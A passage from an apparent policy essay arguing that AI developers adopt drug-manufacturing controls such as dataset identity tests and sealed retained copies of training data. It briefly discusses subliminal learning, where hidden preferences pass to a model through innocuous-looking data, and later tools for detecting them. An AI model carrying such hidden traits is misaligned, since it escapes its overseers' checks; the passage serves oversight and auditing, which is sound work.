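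### Checks that work without a prediction

The strongest argument for borrowing controls from drug manufacturing is that several of them are useful even when nobody can predict a model's behavior from its data. An identity test catches a mistaken or substituted dataset. An auditor might find that a vendor sold a model's answers as human work, and learn which model wrote them. Outsiders could then test that model for traits it might have passed on.

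Retained samples may be even more valuable, because people can later examine them with tests that don't exist yet. In 2008, manufacturers searched old heparin for a contaminant that no one had thought to look for when the heparin was made. Methods for analyzing training data are also improving quickly. When Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025, nobody had a reliable way to recover a hidden preference from lists of numbers. A year later, SALVE could often do so. A developer could now search its 2025 data for such preferences if it had kept the data. Otherwise, it could only test the model.

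Storage would cost little compared with training. At about four bytes per token, Apertus's 17 trillion tokens would take roughly 70 terabytes. The legal difficulties are greater, because a corpus may contain personal information that people are entitled to have deleted, and copyrighted text that a developer would rather not keep as evidence against itself. A regulator could require developers to store a sealed copy for a fixed number of years and open it only to investigate a serious incident. The developer would also need to record the order of the data and the rewarded tasks, because the text alone wouldn't explain a trait the model learned from its scoring rule.
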